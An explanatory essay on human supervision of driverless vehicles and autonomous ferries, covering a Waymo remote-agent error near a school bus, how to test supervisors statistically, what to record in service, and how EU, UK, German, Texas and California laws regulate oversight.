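Markey's report raises two questions that don't fit this case well: whether the agent had an American driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, and the bus had its stop arms out throughout the exchange, so a picture a second old would have shown much the same scene. Both are fair questions about Waymo's overseas staff, who hold Philippine licences and learn American road rules in training. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

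The chance that a wrong answer leads to a wrong action is

P(agent is wrong) × P(car accepts the answer, given that it is wrong)

The companies' assurances concern the second factor, and they are believable for some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to ride across it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as it does in a video Waymo has published. But in Austin the car asked about a fact it was unsure of, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer, and the second factor was probably close to one.

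The agent and the car are therefore not independent safeguards for this kind of question. The hypothetical school bus design has the same weakness. The agent's advice can also make things worse, as it apparently did here, since the car had stopped correctly before it requested advice. Nobody has published what the car would have done without an answer.

In the invented design, the car rejects permission to pass if it detects a stop arm. This works only if the car gives its own detection more weight than the agent's "No". The wording of the question also matters. A "No" to "Is this a school bus with active signals?" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Separate questions about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arms would force the agent to look at each, and the car would keep waiting if the answers were inconsistent.

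Incentives may also affect the agents' answers. Waymo measures its agents' accuracy and speed, and suspends their certification when they make a mistake. Measuring speed makes sense when cars are waiting in traffic, but it could encourage a quick "No" when the agent should look longer. There is no evidence that this happened in Austin. A company could remove this pressure by not timing answers when an error could injure someone.

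Waymo recalled its cars' software in December 2025 to fix how they behave around school buses, and reported that it had finished updating the affected vehicles that November. On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator has not said how many of them involved a remote agent's answer, so they may have several causes.

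Waymo could have a second agent answer such questions without seeing the first one's reply, and let the car go only if both agree. This would catch slips, though less often if both agents looked at the same poor picture. In the example of one request an hour, checking every request this way would double the number of busy agents from 25 to 50. If only one request in a hundred concerned a school bus, checking only those requests would take a quarter of one agent's time.

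## Testing supervision and meeting legal requirements

A company that has a second agent check for school buses needs to know whether two agents miss fewer buses than one. It can't find this out by driving the car round a test track or by quizzing agents who know that every picture contains a bus.

Testing a machine alone measures f, the rate of dangerous machine errors, but not dr, the share of those errors that a supervisor handles. It can also miss failures that involve both the machine and the supervisor. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of US workshops, warns that coordination between a system and its operator may itself introduce failures. In Austin, the car stopped correctly for the school bus and drove on only after an agent gave it a wrong answer, so the car might well have passed a test on its own.

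Testing an alert person who expects a fault will probably give a value for dr that is much too high. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people's checking lapsed after a single correct task, and a supervisor on an ordinary shift may have seen thousands in a row.

In *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021) report that one discussion group of specialists agreed that existing ways of checking how people and machines work together were inadequate. Most of the group thought enough time and money would solve the problem.

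### Designing a joint test

Suppose the owners of the self-steering ferry want to test its supervisor. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Copy the job.** The supervisor sits at the usual desk with the usual screens, a second ferry to watch and a phone that rings. Some sessions take place at night.
2. **Let nothing happen.** The ferry crosses back and forth without trouble for hours.
3. **Introduce one fault without warning.** For example, the ferry mistakes a row of moored boats for open water.
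4. **Record the whole response.** The testers note when the supervisor looked, when they understood, what they did, and whether it prevented the collision.
5. **Run the same fault with no supervisor.** If the ferry would have stopped anyway, the supervisor gets no credit.
6. **Run sessions with no fault at all.** Any interventions in these are needless, and the testers count them towards u.

Companies will most want to shorten the second step, because it fills a simulator with people watching an uneventful crossing. In Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, so a two-hour session should capture some of it. No session can reproduce a year without trouble, but the company can get closer by inserting simulated faults into real shifts, as airports do with fictional weapons in X-ray images. Supervisors should agree to the practice without knowing the dates,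 and their response to a simulated fault must not steer a real ferry.

Testing one supervisor and one machine also leaves out the failures that overwhelmed Waymo's staff in San Francisco. These need tests of their own:

| Condition | How to stage it | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Mass failure | Send requests from 300 cars at once to the staff of an ordinary shift | Cars wait in traffic, or answers get less accurate as the queue grows |
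| Lost connection | Cut the link while an assistant is answering, then restore it | The car acts on an old answer, or the assistant thinks it arrived |
| Wrong advice from the person | Tell an assistant to report that a loading school bus is not loading | The car passes the bus |
| Wrong advice from the machine | Have the software recommend a route through a closed street | The assistant approves it |

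Testers should combine some of these, because one event can cause several at once. A company that tests the queue on one day and the connection on another could pass both tests and still fail in the next blackout.

A good test result can also stop applying when conditions change. Topcu and colleagues point out that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in the context it assumes. If a company doubles the number of cars per agent, changes the screen or starts service in a snowy city, it has to repeat at least the tests that the change affects.

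### The rule of three

Suppose supervisors miss a fraction p of faults. The chance that they miss none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that a clean result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 100 trials produce no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials. If the testers allow for some misses, they need more:

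| Misses | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The company should choose a row before it starts testing, because if it keeps going until it gets 299 consecutive trials without a miss, almost any supervisors will eventually pass. Good supervisors would also often fail the top row's test. Those who miss only 0.5% of faults, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a miss 22% of the time. With 628 trials and two misses allowed, they would pass about 39% of the time.

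Running this many trials takes a long time if each one needs a long quiet period. At one fault per two-hour session, 300 trials take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks in one simulator. Giving 30 people ten faults each would be faster, but the trials would no longer be independent. Someone who has met three faults that day expects a fourth, and a single poor supervisor could account for most of the misses.

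The trials must also resemble the faults that matter, because 300 correct responses to an engine alarm don't show that supervisors would notice a ferry misreading moored boats when no alarm sounds. Small studies establish very little about rare failures. If all nine crews in EASA's A350 experiment had handled some task perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been 28%.

The same rule shows that a modest test mileage proves little. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of driverless cars must complete 50,000 miles at each phase of testing, and a maker of heavy lorries 500,000. With no injury crashes in 50,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about 3.8 per million miles by the estimate behind Waymo's figures, so showing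 a lower rate than theirs would take nearly 800,000 miles without an injury crash. California's mileage requirement is therefore better understood as a minimum of experience than as proof of safety. The state also asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles are safe and that the company runs them safely.

### Why accident rates respond slowly

A company that skips the simulator and relies on the accident rate in service will have trouble testing a very safe system, as Holbrook and colleagues explain. They cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident per ten million operations, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics.

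The figure is plausible given some arithmetic. At that rate, 30 million flights a year would have three fatal accidents on average. If a safety measure halved the risk, a year with one accident or none would look like success, but even at the old rate, such a year would happen by chance about one time in five. Over six years, the old rate would lead to an average of 18 accidents. Nine or fewer would be quite convincing evidence that the risk had fallen, since at the old rate that would happen in only about one six-year period in 65.

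By that time, as Holbrook and colleagues also note, airlines will have changed thousands of other things, so nobody can be sure which change reduced the risk. If the measure was to remove a pilot and the risk doubled instead of falling, people would die while the evidence was being collected.

Driverless taxis have the more common kinds of crash often enough to track changes in the rate. At about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and four million miles a week, Waymo would have nearly three injury crashes a week, enough to reveal a large change within months. Deaths are far too rare to reveal a change that quickly, and injuries that result from an agent's wrong answer may be too.

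### What to record in service

Operators therefore need measures that change faster than accidents do. Each of them can mislead:

| What to record | What it is good for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help, per mile and by type | Staffing, and finding scenes the machine handles badly | A fall may mean that the machine has started guessing |
| Response times | Showing whether people can keep up | An average hides the slowest answers and the requests nobody answered |
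| Advice the machine refused | Finding errors by the assistant or the machine | Few refusals may mean good advice, or a machine that accepts anything |
| Wrong advice | Estimating how often the person is wrong | Errors that did no harm, unless someone checks a random sample of answers |
| Near misses | Warning of accidents to come | Events that neither the sensors nor the staff noticed |
| Useful interventions | Estimating what the supervisor adds | Early actions, which leave no visible problem behind |

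The last row matters most in deciding whether to keep a supervisor. It is also the hardest to fill in, because the operator must estimate what would have happened without each intervention.

Direct observation can help capture early actions. Holbrook and colleagues describe the Day-to-Day Safety Survey, in which trained observers watch British and Irish air traffic controllers and record what they do before anything goes wrong. The survey covers only five habits, including how controllers scan their displays and how actively they listen. Controllers may also behave better when watched, but the survey records work that incident forms leave out.

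California's new reporting rules show how much the definition of a reportable event matters. Companies testing self-driving cars used to report disengagements. That requirement penalised test drivers for taking over cautiously, and it did not apply to companies with full deployment permits. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, companies must instead report crashes, miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations", and those with testing permits must also report hard braking.

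An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the vehicle or drives it, on the spot or remotely. The report must include how long the stop lasted, whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other vehicles from the same company were stuck at the same time. These details are useful, and the last could reveal a mass failure. But at most 63 of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout would meet this definition, because in the others the cars started driving again by themselves. The briefing's list also omits how often cars request help and how often the answers are wrong. Seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey how often their cars request help.

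### What the laws require

A law can require a person, such as a qualified supervisor. It can require a capability, such as a way to stop the machine. Or it can require an outcome, such as fewer crashes than human drivers have. Most laws combine these, but the emphasis differs:

| Law | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A capability: people can oversee the system effectively |
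| German Road Traffic Act | In force for driverless vehicles since 2021 | A person: the technical supervisor |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 | An outcome: safety at least equal to careful, competent drivers |
| Maritime code for autonomous ships | Voluntary at first, with a compulsory code planned for 2032 | A person: a master, who may be ashore |
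| Texas Senate Bill 2807 | Authorisation compulsory since 28 May 2026 | A capability: the vehicle can stop safely by itself |
| California regulations | Approved on 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in | All three |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output, and stop it safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

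These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as safety components in managing road traffic or electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most cars, trains, ships and aircraft, which the Act leaves to each industry's rules. The Commission only has to take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new rules for those industries.

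German law requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it cannot continue under its normal rules. The supervisor does not have to watch it constantly. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must reach a safe fallback state if it loses its connection. The law therefore requires much of what the invented school bus design does. An ordinance also sets qualifications for the supervisor, but these do not show how well a person performs after three uneventful hours.

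Under the United Kingdom's 2024 Act, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore cannot make an inadequate vehicle qualify by paying someone to watch it. For journeys with nobody aboard who could take over, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems, so people are still involved, but as part of an organisation. The standard of a "careful and competent" driver is attractive but hard to measure, because crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

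The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, learn from experience with it, and bring a compulsory code into force on 1 January 2032. Its negotiators agreed that every such ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, however autonomous the ship is. This keeps the clear line of authority that seafarers and coastguards rely on, but it doesn't ensure that a master ashore will know enough to use that authority.

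The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) does not require a human driver or a driving licence while the automatic system is engaged. The vehicle must obey traffic law, record data and be able to stop safely if its driving system fails. A company that runs vehicles commercially with no driver must also give the state a plan that explains to emergency services how to reach a "fleet support specialist", who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating. The Act sets no qualifications for this person or time limit for answering. Companies confirm in writing that they meet the conditions, and the Texas motor vehicle department must approve them if the paperwork is complete.

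California sets standards for people, machines and results together. Remote assistants and remote drivers need training and a valid driving licence, which may be foreign. They must be able to immobilise the vehicle and follow instructions from emergency services. Since 1 July 2026, someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Local officials can also electronically close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave.

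The 30-second rule is the closest these laws come to a performance standard for supervision. It sensibly measures what the caller experiences and lets the company decide on staffing, but it covers only speed. None of the main provisions above limits how often a supervisor may miss a fault or give a wrong answer.

### How Texas and California enforce their rules

Within months, California used its new rules to ban Waymo from freeways. Waymo had restricted its freeway service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles over 13 such incidents. Freeway service resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing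 traffic, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every state, although the order covered only California. Its cars may still use ordinary streets.

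Under the previous rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit. It can now limit the roads, hours, weather or number of cars, which makes it easier to act before anyone is hurt. Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Suppose, hypothetically, that cars had entered one in every 1,000 closures they met. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with no entries to show that the rate had fallen. It would have to collect most of them in simulation or with specialists behind the wheel.

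More remote assistants might not have prevented these incidents, because a car that does not recognise a closure would not request help with it. A supervisor with a map of planned roadworks could have kept the whole fleet away from the closures.

The process in Texas is slower. If the state's motor vehicle department decides that a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, it must notify the company and allow a reasonable period to correct the problem before it can restrict or suspend the authorisation. The company can ask for a review before the decision takes effect. A vehicle endangers the public if it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to, so one that only blocks a street may not qualify. Yet the department may suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents. The procedure protects companies from hasty decisions, but it would have been poorly suited to the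 incidents on Route 101, where California acted in six days.

Police in both states can act against traffic violations. In Texas the citation goes to the company that holds the authorisation, or to the vehicle's owner if no company holds one. In California an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. The California State Assembly briefing notes that the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and might eventually lose their licence.

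### The criticism that oversight laws protect weak systems

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's errors. He argues that the policies still offer reassurance, so governments adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject. Similarly, Boeing's optimistic assumptions about pilots made MCAS look acceptable on paper.

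In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for an accident, even after having little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

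Defenders of oversight can reply that the operator in Tempe was not simply a scapegoat, since her own inattention contributed to the crash. Both she and the company can be to blame, and Elish's idea is most useful as a warning against blaming the first person identified without considering who else was responsible.

Green's evidence also comes mainly from officials who review an algorithm's recommendations, for example about defendants or welfare claimants. Their task is close to approving each action, where people tend to defer to the machine. The evidence applies less well to an assistant who helps a stationary car or a manager who recalls a fleet before a storm. These people contribute information or authority that the machine lacks, and a slow response is not necessarily dangerous.

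Some laws are already meant to keep blame from falling on the nearest person. The British Act protects someone in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and holds a company responsible instead. Texas treats the automatic system as the vehicle's operator and sends the ticket to the company. German law leaves more of the blame with the individual, and requires the vehicle's keeper to insure the technical supervisor against liability. None of these laws stops a company from dismissing an agent for a mistake that the company's own screen design or staffing made likely.

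Green wants organisations to show evidence that their proposed oversight will work before they adopt a system, and to submit that evidence to public review. He does not propose removing people from these systems. For autonomous vehicles, the evidence would come from joint tests like those described above, recording the number of trials, the quiet periods and the misses. These tests would cost far more than naming a supervisor on a form, and the expense would be hardest on small operators. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring this evidence only where the safety case relies on the supervisor to prevent harm. A company that could not show its supervisors catching a particular fault would then have to make the machine safe against that fault without relying on them.
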